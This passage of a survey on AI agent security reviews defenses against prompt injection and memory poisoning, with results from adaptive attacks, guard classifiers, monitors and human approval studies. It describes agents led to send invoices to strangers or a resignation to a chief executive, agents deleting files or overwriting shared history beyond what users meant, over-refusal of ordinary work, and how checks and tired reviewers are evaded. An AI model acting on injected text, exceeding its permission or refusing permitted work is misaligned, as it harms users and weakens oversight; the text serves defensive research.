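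How well the labels work depends on the acting model. In a separate test with correct labels, GPT-5.4 mini still took the forbidden action in 33.1% of cases when the memory's text did not mention the source. The tests also assumed that attackers could not tamper with the source information. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which one planted line defeated a simple provenance check on most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. They recommend that the scaffold itself attach the label when a tool returns a result, instead of trusting anything in the text. A model that assigns labels could still be attacked, because it has to read the untrusted material.

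A-MemGuard instead compares a retrieved memory with related ones, looks for disagreement, and stores lessons from past mistakes. ExpGuard, by Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), estimates how risky a memory is for the task at hand. To train the risk predictor, they ran the same task twice from the same starting point, once with the original memory and once with its instructions neutralized. The difference in outcomes showed whether the memory had helped an attack or spoiled legitimate work. In use, the risk score is

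*r* = max(*p*<sub>attack</sub>, *p*<sub>task failure</sub>).

If *r* reaches a chosen threshold, a language model rewrites the memory and ExpGuard scores it again. Memories that remain too risky never enter the prompt. The table averages Chen and colleagues' results over three attacks on three benchmarks.

| Defense | Attack success | Range | Legitimate tasks completed | Added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
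| None | 57.4% | 44.6–71.6% | 31.5% | none |
| A-MemGuard | 20.0% | 10.9–29.1% | 59.6% | 13.2 seconds |
| ExpGuard | 15.1% | 8.8–26.5% | 65.6% | 9.7 seconds |

Both defenses help a great deal, but roughly one attack in seven still gets past ExpGuard. The attacks tested were versions of existing ones, not designed to evade ExpGuard, so an attacker who tried to evade it might do better. The threshold needs careful tuning. With the threshold at zero, no attack succeeded, but agents completed only 11% to 13% of their tasks because ExpGuard withheld every memory it assessed. ExpGuard also acts only when an agent explicitly retrieves a memory, so it would miss notes that a scaffold loads automatically.

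None of these methods clearly solves the problem in *The Memory Trap*. A provenance label would correctly record that the user waived confirmation. A consistency check might find no conflict among ten notes from ten harmless chores. ExpGuard's estimate of task failure could in principle catch such a note, but Chen and colleagues tested the full defense only against attacks.

Letting users review and delete memories has similar limits. A user can spot an invented preference or an old address, but may approve "prefers action over confirmation" because it is true. After a memory is poisoned, the user also needs to find every note derived from it, so the scaffold must record the sources of each note. Wiping memory between tasks avoids this search but also removes useful notes.

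Liang and colleagues suggest storing each permission with the task and occasion it came from, and asking the user again before taking an irreversible action based on a remembered preference. The email assistant could then use a note about newsletters to avoid asking the user many small questions, but it would still need new approval to permanently delete an invoice.

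## Can a model be trained or instructed to resist?

Guardrails in the model are meant to make harmful tool requests less likely, so that fewer reach the scaffold. They can cover every tool, including those the developer never anticipated. But the model still chooses its output by probability, and an attacker can search for text that makes harmful requests more likely again.

### Rules and labels in the prompt

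The simplest of these guardrails is a rule in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's request. The developer of the email assistant might instruct it to treat emails as information and never obey them. This rule doesn't change the model itself, so on every call it has to outweigh whatever the emails contain.

Rules can still make a large difference, as cautious instructions did for GPT-5.2 in Cartagena and Teixeira's simulated jobs. However, *When Context Gets Root* (2026) warns that such rules are neither stable nor guaranteed when a tool returns adversarial text. Users can help by making specific requests. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) advises against requests like "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because broad requests make it easier for hidden text to influence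 the agent.

Two other techniques are meant to keep the model's attention on the user. Spotlighting separates trusted from untrusted text with special markers and tells the model to concentrate on the trusted part. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. An attacker can defeat both by presenting the harmful action as a necessary step in the user's task, because a model concentrating on the task then has a reason to comply.

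### Ranking the sources of instructions

Training can give such labels more force. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares an undefended model to a computer that runs every program with full system privileges, and proposes training models to defer to the more privileged source when instructions conflict. In the version that Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, use at OpenAI, the system prompt ranks highest, followed by the developer, the user and the output of tools. If *B*<sub>0</sub> is the set of all possible replies and *C*<sub>i</sub> the set that satisfies the instructions of source *i*, the permitted replies are

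*B*<sub>i</sub> = *B*<sub>i−1</sub> ∩ *C*<sub>i</sub> if this set is not empty, and *B*<sub>i−1</sub> otherwise.

If the user wants to approve every deletion and an email contains an instruction to delete something immediately, the model can't follow both, so it should ignore the email. But an injected instruction may not conflict with anything the user said. The email assistant's user never mentioned sending invoices, so a rule that rejects only conflicting instructions would, read literally, let the assistant send them to a stranger who asks. Models therefore also have to learn to treat tool output as untrusted, whether or not it contradicts the user.

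Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini on exercises with a simple high-priority rule, such as never using a certain word. Another model wrote lower-priority messages meant to make GPT-5 Mini break the rule, testing them on its current version and revising them. A short program checked each reply, and GPT-5 Mini earned a reward for obeying the rule.

After the training, paid testers, who could revise their attacks, broke the rules in 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2%, even though they made more attempts per task. The model's resistance to a fixed set of agent injections rose from 44% to 100%, but on the public benchmark CyberSecEval 2 it rose only from 88% to 91%. The training also made system-prompt rules more effective. With a safety policy in the prompt, unsafe replies fell from 6.6% to 0.7%.

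The ranking provides no guarantee, partly because it depends on correct labels. *When Context Gets Root* points out that training leads a model to give more influence to text with a privileged label. If a scaffold presented a compaction summary as the user's words, a stranger's instruction in that summary would gain the user's authority.

A model may also learn caution instead of which instructions take priority. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) examined a technique that adds a learned signal to each token to mark its source. The technique mainly changed how readily the model refused, rather than how accurately it resolved conflicts between instructions.

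### Training on simulated injections

Developers can also train a model directly on injections. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how an earlier method, Meta-SecAlign, does this. Meta-SecAlign takes an ordinary request that comes with data and inserts a second request into the data. Training then makes a reply that answers the user's request more likely relative to one that answers the inserted request, which should teach the model to ignore requests inside data.

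Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to train Claude to resist prompt injections. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Anthropic exposes Claude to injections in simulated web content and rewards it for identifying and refusing them.

If the training attacks all look alike, the model may only learn to recognize their style. *CoDeL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) argues that defenses trained on fixed attacks learn surface cues instead of the distinction between serving the user and obeying someone else. Such defenses fail when the harmful request looks like a normal part of the work.

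### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions tested twelve published defenses with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). Attack success rates near zero had originally been reported for most of the defenses, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

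The defenses fell into four groups:

- Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching and RPO change the prompt. RPO searches automatically for a prompt that blocks jailbreaks.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate detectors that screen text.
- Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden test that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

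Nasr and colleagues used several kinds of attacker, including language models trained by reinforcement learning to defeat a particular defense. These models succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel. Another attacker used a language model to propose injections and improve them with feedback, with up to 800 attempts in each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. It succeeded in 96% of the scenarios against Meta-SecAlign, compared with a previously reported 2% for AgentDojo's fixed attacks.

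The table shows the results of this search for the seven other defenses tested on AgentDojo. The first three columns of figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defense | Tasks completed without attack | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Adaptive attack on GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
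| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

Some defenses helped GPT-5 Mini. Spotlighting, for example, lowered the attack success rate from 75% to 47%, although Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would let attackers overcome this defense too. PIGuard was the most resistant defense on Gemini, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 74% to 39%.

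More than 500 people also attacked AgentDojo agents in a contest with $20,000 in prizes. In each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded. The search succeeded in 69% of them.

However, most individual submissions failed, and a defense could make success rarer without preventing it. In one scenario, MELON reduced the share of successful submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning from 11.1% to 0.4%. In another, Spotlighting seemed to make Gemini 2.5 Flash more vulnerable, as the share rose from 28.8% to 43.7%. These comparisons are rough because each covers a single scenario and participants differed in skill and effort.

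### Why a fixed test overstates a defense

Let *s*(*a*) be the probability that attack *a* succeeds. A test with a fixed list of attacks *A* measures the average,

(1/|*A*|) Σ<sub>a∈A</sub> *s*(*a*),

but a determined attacker looks for the largest *s*(*a*) among all the texts they can write and try. Training against the attacks in *A* can bring the average close to zero and leave the maximum almost unchanged. This is especially likely when the list is public, because developers can build a defense around it.

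A fixed test may reveal little about a defense. AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense, so a developer who added any of the seven defenses and ran this test would have seen a perfect score without learning whether the defense helped.

Adaptive tests can prove that a defense is broken but not that it is secure, as Nasr and colleagues acknowledge, because a better attacker might still break it. Like the Shade tests, these tests can also overstate the everyday danger by giving the attacker ample computing power and feedback.

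### Training against attackers that improve

If fixed training attacks are the problem, one remedy is to let the attacks improve during training. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI on a very large scale in *GPT-Red*, training an attacking model, also called GPT-Red, alongside a varied group of defending models. GPT-Red earned rewards for successful attacks, and the defenders earned them for resisting while still completing the user's task. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6.

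OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the automated attacker GPT-Red found a working injection against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios modeled on a public contest, while human attackers did so in 13%. This reverses the result of *The Attacker Moves Second*, where people beat the automated search.

GPT-5.6 was much more resistant. Fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded in the contest scenarios, and 0.05% of its direct injections, which come from the person typing to the model, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 did worse on attacks and types of task that OpenAI had withheld from training. It resisted between just over 50% and 89% of those attacks, depending on the test, although grading errors may account for some of the failures. GPT-Red supplied both the training attacks and many of the test attacks, so an attacker with a different style might do better.

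Other researchers have tried similar methods. *CoER* (2026) trains the attacker and the defender against earlier versions of each other as well as the latest ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) rewards the simulated attacker for variety. Its two defended models had average attack success rates of 2.92% and 3.75% across six adaptive attacks and kept most of their usefulness.

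SecPO changes what the model learns from each attack as well as the attacks themselves. Both SecPO and Meta-SecAlign minimize a loss of the form

−log σ( β [ log (*p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>w</sub> | *x*<sub>inj</sub>) / *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y*<sub>w</sub> | *x*<sub>ref</sub>)) − log (*p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>l</sub> | *x*<sub>inj</sub>) / *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y*<sub>l</sub> | *x*<sub>ref</sub>)) ] ),

where *p*<sub>θ</sub> is the model in training, *p*<sub>0</sub> is the original model, and *x*<sub>inj</sub> is the input with the injection. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the model favors the right answer more strongly than the original did. In Meta-SecAlign, *x*<sub>ref</sub> is also the injected input, so the standard of comparison is a model that may have fallen for the attack. In SecPO, *x*<sub>ref</sub> is the same input without the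 injection.

Suppose the original model's odds of giving the right answer rather than the wrong one are 99 to 1 on clean text but 1 to 9 after an injection. Partway through training, the odds on the injected text reach 9 to 1. Meta-SecAlign compares these odds with the original 1 to 9, an 81-fold improvement, so its training signal weakens. SecPO compares them with the original 99 to 1, which is still 11 times higher, so its training signal stays strong.

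The training attacks are also stronger, because for each example an attacking model tries 240 injections against the current version of a small Llama model and keeps the best. Chen and colleagues then reused these attacks to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, and tested it on 80 AgentDojo scenarios with up to 800 adaptive attempts in each. Attackers succeeded in 81.3% of scenarios against the undefended model, 78.8% with Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% with SecPO. The SecPO result is based on only seven successful attacks, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 4% and 17%.

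Both changes were necessary. In a separate test on instruction-following tasks, stronger training attacks alone lowered the attack success rate from 93.7% to 60.9%, and adding the new loss lowered it to 13.3%.

The attacks that still worked often presented an unauthorized action as a step the task required. In 75 of 140 successful attacks on another benchmark, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user might notice nothing wrong. The average cost of a successful AgentDojo attack rose from $5.92 to $34.90, which is still low if the target is a company's private files. SecPO also depends on the scaffold labeling untrusted text correctly, and Chen and colleagues tested it mainly with the model's reasoning switched off.

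### The cost in refused work

A low attack success rate is of little use if the agent also stops doing ordinary work. After SecPO training, the Qwen model completed 90.7% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, up from 89.7%. On AgentDyn, where an agent has to change its plans in response to what it reads, its completion rate stayed at 71.7%.

Some commercial models seem to lose more usefulness when they resist attacks. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% of the AgentDyn tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%, and they attribute much of Opus 5's shortfall to excessive refusals. There were only 60 tasks, so the gap between the models is eight tasks. OpenAI reports that its training against GPT-Red left normal capabilities unaffected and did not make GPT-5.6 refuse legitimate requests by default.

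Training can limit unnecessary refusals if it penalizes them. Guo and colleagues trained a model partly on harmless requests that looked forbidden, and counted a refusal as a failure. When they left these requests out, the model resisted slightly more attacks, but its helpfulness score on safety-related conversations fell from 77% to 61%. With the full training, the model's score for matching users' preferences still fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

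### Whether injection can be solved

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In a recent test, its automated attacker had planted a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user asked Atlas to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI then trained a new version on such attacks and strengthened the surrounding safeguards to make attacks more difficult and costly. Anthropic called injection "far from a solved problem" when it released Opus 4.5, and Wallace and colleagues wrote much the same about robustness in July 2026, after the improvements in GPT-5.6.

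*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives a reason to expect no complete solution. Whether an agent should pass on information depends on the context, and an attacker can always invent a context that makes a forbidden transfer look legitimate. If the developer tightens the rules, the agent will block some legitimate transfers. For example, an email saying that the user's accountant has a new address could be true or false, and the agent may not be able to tell from the inbox alone. The attacker's text doesn't have to contain an instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that false data can also make agents take unintended actions.

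This argument shows that a trade-off exists but not how severe it is. It is compatible with a success rate of 40% or of 0.01%, and the difference matters a great deal to users.

The Decoder objected to OpenAI's comparison with scams because people can learn to recognize a scam, whereas only OpenAI can fix its model. It concluded that agents are hard to justify for banking or confidential documents until someone fixes the flaw. That conclusion is reasonable if the model is the only protection. With a separate check, an attack has to get past both the check and the model. If each fails to stop 10% of attacks, and they fail independently, 1% would get through.

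In practice, the gain can be smaller. When Guo and colleagues added a monitor to their trained model, the testers' success rate fell by about two-fifths, from 11.7% to 7.1%. The monitor was a copy of the same model, so text that fooled one may often have fooled the other. Anthropic's added safeguards did better in the company's browser tests, where the reported success rate against Opus 5 was zero. According to The Decoder, that result holds only when the safeguards are switched on.

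## How well do separate checks, by another model or a person, catch dangerous actions?

A language model can often recognize a dangerous action when asked about it, yet take the same action while working as an agent. A separate check could therefore help even if the checker is no more capable than the agent. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, measured this gap with 328 cases in which agents had done something risky with simulated tools. A typical risk is that an agent asked to free up space on a nearly full disk deletes files without checking whether they matter.

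Nine models took three tests on each case. When they read a short description of the action and were asked whether it was risky, they said yes at least 98% of the time. When they read the full record of the agent's steps, they recognized the risk in 60% to 88% of cases. When they took over as the agent just before the risky step, they acted safely in 5% to 26% of cases. The gap between recognizing and avoiding a risk was no smaller in more capable models.

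These figures probably exaggerate the gap. Every case was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% on both recognition tests. The tests also used only cases in which agents had already failed.

Tang and colleagues then added a verifier, a second copy of the agent's model that reviewed each proposed action and returned criticism if it found a risk. Before the review, another call to the model condensed the agent's record into a short description, the form in which models recognize risks best. In one example, the verifier flagged the date range of some financial data when it worked without the description, but with the description it flagged that the agent was about to send the data without the user's consent.

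Across eight models, the average share of safe runs rose from 14% to 69%. Risky runs fell by about 64%, from 86% to 31%. Tang and colleagues report a 55.3% reduction in risky actions, but that figure is the drop in percentage points. Safety instructions in the prompt raised the safe share to 45% without a verifier, so much of the gain did not require a second model. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and a language model scored the runs.

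### What guard models inspect

Many guard models began as chatbot filters that look for harmful text in what a model reads or writes. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested two such filters on tool calls. Llama Guard 3 caught 81% of unsafe calls when the user's request was harmful, but only 15% and 22% on two sets of records that included prompt injections. Qwen3Guard caught 85% on the harmful requests and under 8% on the other two sets. A request to email some invoices contains no harmful language, so these filters have little to detect. Filters trained specifically on injections do better against known attacks, but adaptive attacks usually got past the four that Nasr and colleagues tested.

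Mou and colleagues trained a guard of their own, TS-Guard, to inspect each tool call before the scaffold runs it. The guard judges whether the user's request is harmful, whether the call is connected to an injected instruction, and whether the call is safe. Its training reward was

*r* = 1 − *w*/3,

where *w* is the number of these three judgments it got wrong. On records from AgentDojo, TS-Guard caught 89% of unsafe calls. Its published accuracy implies that it also flagged about 7% of safe ones. GPT-4o, in the same role, caught every unsafe call but flagged about 62% of the safe ones.

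How the scaffold responds to an alarm matters as much as the detection. Without a guard, an agent based on GPT-4o completed 27% of its AgentDojo tasks under attack, and 56% of the attacks succeeded. With a scaffold that filtered inputs and stopped the agent at the first alarm, 1% of attacks succeeded, but task completion fell to 21%. When the scaffold instead passed TS-Guard's explanation to the agent and let it try again, the attack success rate was still only about 1%, and task completion rose to 43%.

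Other guards inspect the plan behind a call. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TRIAD, whose guard reads the agent's stated plan and intended call, then chooses "proceed", "update" or "refuse". Suppose a planted paragraph leads the email assistant to plan a search for invoices. A refusal would end the whole inbox review, but with "update" the guard tells the assistant what went wrong and lets it revise the plan, up to three times. Sun and colleagues trained the 9-billion-parameter guard on explanations that GPT-5.4 wrote for recorded runs.

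TRIAD was tested on Agent Security Bench, which combines 51 ordinary tasks with 40 malicious instructions. The table shows results with and without a guard. The averages for TRIAD cover injections in both tool results and the user's own request, while the other rows for this benchmark cover only injections in tool results.

| Guard and agent | Benchmark | Attack success, without → with guard | Legitimate tasks completed, without → with guard |
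|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard with feedback, GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 56.2% → 1.2% | 26.9% → 42.8% |
| TS-Guard with feedback, Qwen2.5-14B | AgentDojo | 17.6% → 1.8% | 42.6% → 42.7% |
| TRIAD, average of four models | Agent Security Bench | 74.5% → 10.4% | 28.5% → 68.6% |
| TRIAD, GPT-5.1 | Agent Security Bench | 27.4% → 11.4% | 70.4% → 72.8% |
| TRIAD, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Agent Security Bench | 88.7% → 6.1% | 36.4% → 81.3% |
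| ToolSafe, Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested by Sun and colleagues | Agent Security Bench | 88.7% → 4.7% | 36.4% → 10.2% |

The last row conflicts with Mou and colleagues' finding that their guard preserves useful work. The scaffold may explain part of the difference. ToolSafe reads tool calls from plain text, and Sun and colleagues could not get it to work with GPT-5.1. They were also testing a rival to their own system, so independent researchers need to repeat the comparison.

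TRIAD raised the four agents' average refusal rate on harmless AgentHarm tasks from 1.6% to 15.6%. In tests with one agent, it also raised the average time per step from 1.9 to 7.0 seconds. The attacks were fixed texts of the "ignore previous instructions" type, so the results are little evidence of how well TRIAD would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

### Predicting what an action will lead to

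Some actions do harm only several steps later. Predictive guardrails try to catch these by having a model forecast the consequences of an action before the scaffold runs it. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that received no forecasts, agents that could request one and ignore it, and agents whose scaffold checked proposed actions and blocked those with a bad forecast. A blocked agent had to propose another action, which the scaffold also checked.

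The agents worked on office-style digital tasks with access rules, and on simulated household tasks. For the digital tasks, the table shows scores out of 100 for following the rules and completing the tasks. For the household tasks, it shows the share that agents verifiably completed safely.

| Model | Digital safety, no forecast | Optional forecast | Compulsory check | Digital completion, none → compulsory | Household tasks completed safely, none → compulsory |
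|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The compulsory check made all four models safer on digital tasks, but on household tasks it helped only Gemini. Optional forecasts made two of the four models less safe on digital tasks. The compulsory check also increased average token use per digital task from about 135,000 to 850,000.

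Zhao and colleagues looked for the cause in both the forecasts and how agents used them. They had seven models judge recorded runs and predict whether the current action, or a particular action up to five steps later, would break a rule. Accuracy was often high, but it is misleading when most actions are safe. If 5% of actions are risky, a model that labels every action safe is 95% accurate but catches none of the risky ones. The relevant measure is recall, the share of risky actions that the model flags. For several models, recall dropped sharply for actions after the current one, even though accuracy held steady.

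They then altered the forecasts given to the Qwen agent. When they replaced the explanation with unrelated text, the agent's safety score on digital tasks rose by 3.5 points and its completion score fell by 10.5. When they reversed the forecasts, swapping "safe" and "risky", its safety score reached 90.1 and its completion score fell to 13.7. They concluded that agents do not faithfully use the forecasts' content.

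The altered forecasts are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Four of the five alterations left the guard's underlying verdict unchanged, so it could still block risky actions regardless of the explanation. In the reversed condition, the guard blocked actions it had predicted to be safe, and an agent that can do very little has few chances to break rules. The results do show that a guard can earn a high safety score just by obstructing the agent.

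In a further test, Zhao and colleagues ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and gave the agent the real outcome instead of a forecast. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary forecasts. Correct information about one action at a time is evidently not enough to keep a whole run safe. In a few recorded runs, agents also took a forecast of zero risk as confirmation that an action was safe and went ahead without checking further.

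### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate guard raises mostly false alarms if dangerous actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous, and the guard catches 95% of dangerous actions and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. It will raise about 9.5 real alarms and 99.9 false ones, or roughly 109 in all. The chance that a given alarm is real is

*P*(dangerous | alarm) = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*),

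where π is the share of actions that are dangerous, *r* is the guard's recall and *f* is the share of safe actions it flags. Here this comes to 8.7%.

For half of its alarms to be real, the guard could flag at most about 0.1% of safe actions. TS-Guard flags about 7%, which would produce roughly 740 false alarms in the same 10,000 actions. That rate comes from records full of attacks, so it might be lower on ordinary work.

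False alarms do little harm if the agent just tries a different approach, but much more if each one interrupts a person, who soon learns that most alarms are false.

### People who approve without reading

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most of the actions are safe, so this doesn't prove that users have stopped reading the prompts. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

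The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a smaller randomized experiment in which people were more careful. Participants who reviewed actions individually approved 40.3% of the prompts in which an agent was exceeding its task. In the first 94 valid responses, participants who wrote rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who reviewed actions as they came up.

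*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that tired reviewers can make a stricter guard less safe. Anthropic's figures can illustrate this. Suppose one guard sends a person only a few prompts, which include 80% of dangerous actions, and the person rejects 17% of those dangerous actions. This stops about 14% of all dangerous actions. If a stricter guard forwards every action and the tired reviewer rejects only 5% of the dangerous ones, it stops about a third as many. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google DeepMind has raised the possibility that attackers might tire reviewers deliberately.

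Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically. However, the Singapore Consensus reports that experienced users also interrupt their agents more often, so they may be supervising differently. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against interpreting repeated approval as trust, since it may reflect habit or pressure to deliver. A scaffold that inferred a user's preferences from these approvals could therefore get them wrong.

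Reading an approval prompt carefully is not always enough, because the prompt may leave out what matters. In 31 of the file reports, the prompts were uninformative. For example, a user who approves `python3 setup.py` is approving whatever code that file contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues more broadly that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. The email assistant's user might approve a search for invoices, then approve a message to what looks like the accountant's new address. Neither prompt would show that a stranger's email had suggested both steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that human review is meaningful only if people can see what an agent is doing without relying on what the agent shows them.

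### Replacing the prompt with a classifier

In Claude Code's auto mode, a guard model makes most approval decisions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and edit those in the user's project without a check, since users can undo such edits through version control. The guard model checks shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools unless a narrow rule already allows them.

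The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This prevents the agent from arguing for a bad action and keeps instructions planted in tool results away from the classifier. But the classifier can't always tell where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the name or made it up. A separate probe scans tool results for planted instructions and adds a warning to what the agent reads.

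The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment that errs toward blocking, and the second, which is slower, reasons about each flagged action before deciding. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless calls, while the two stages together blocked only 0.4%. But an action is blocked only if both stages flag it, so adding the second stage raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17% in a set of 52 real cases of overreach. If 10 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, the first stage alone would flag about 860 actions, including nine of the dangerous ones, while the two stages together would block about 48, including eight of the dangerous ones.

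The 17% comes from only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorized by the user. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the history of a shared project. The notes in *The Memory Trap* caused harm in a similar way, by extending a permission beyond what the user meant.

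When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the scaffold goes back to asking the user.

In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Among real sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. In tests with the safety company Apollo Research, changes to the classifier reduced the share of synthetic attacks it missed from 12% to 7%.

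Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer without interruption, and it made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026. Its results support the change for people who approve prompts without checking them, but they don't show that the classifier is better than a careful reviewer. Anthropic's engineers called the switch "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action, and the company still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems. Good average results also don't protect against a new kind of attack, as Rehberger showed by successfully attacking auto mode.

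### When two checks miss the same action

If one check misses a share *m*<sub>1</sub> of dangerous actions and another misses *m*<sub>2</sub>, both miss

*m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> + ρ√(*m*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *m*<sub>1</sub>)*m*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *m*<sub>2</sub>)),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. For two checks that each miss 10%, this comes to 0.01 + 0.09ρ. The earlier figure of 1% therefore holds only if their errors are independent. The share rises to 3.7% if the correlation is 0.3, and to 10% if they always miss the same actions.

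Anthropic's experiment provides a rare real example. Auto mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that testers approved, and testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. It follows that both blocked 137 and missed 110. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed about 100, so the correlation was small (roughly 0.09). Even so, adding the testers' review to auto mode would have reduced the number of missed commands only from 116 to 110. Testers caught 13.6% of all the dangerous commands but only 5% of those that auto mode missed.

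Extra checks add false alarms if any one of them can block an action. Two independent checks that each flag 1% of safe actions will together flag almost 2%.

### A check at every stage

Checks are more likely to complement each other if they inspect different things. *S³* (Xiao, Wang and Sun, 2026) combines six existing safety methods, each assigned to one stage of an agent's work, from the user's request to the results of its tools. A separate guard agent decides which checks to run. If it finds a problem, it tries to fix it so the legitimate task can continue, for example by removing an injected instruction from a tool result.

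They tested the system on 675 simulated household tasks they had designed. The table shows how often the harmful action was carried out with each of four checks alone and with all six together.

| Source of risk | No guard | Input filter | Memory check | Rules for tool calls | Incident response | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection in the user's request | 100% | 39.3% | 100% | 2.2% | 1.5% | 0% |
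| Poisoned memory | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Backdoor in planning | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Wrong choice of tool | 57.8% | 64.4% | 55.6% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 0% |
| Safe plan, wrong action | 95.6% | 95.6% | 88.9% | 97.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Injection in a tool result | 54.8% | 56.3% | 51.1% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 0% |

Some checks left large gaps. The memory check stopped every poisoned memory but none of the injections in the user's request. Incident response, which contains and repairs harm after an action goes wrong, did well on its own against all six risks. The full system's main advantage over incident response alone was that agents safely completed more of their legitimate tasks. They did so in at least 97.8% of cases for every risk, compared with only 4.4% under incident response alone when the agent had chosen the wrong tool.

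The ability to repair damage made most of this difference. When Xiao and colleagues switched it off and only blocked what the guard detected, agents safely completed at most 14.8% of tasks for any of the six risks, and none for four of them. Blocking also didn't help when a safe plan led to a harmful action, because the guard detected the problem only after the harm was done. In one of their examples, an agent spills water on an electrical appliance, and it has to turn off the appliance and remove the water, not just refuse the next step.

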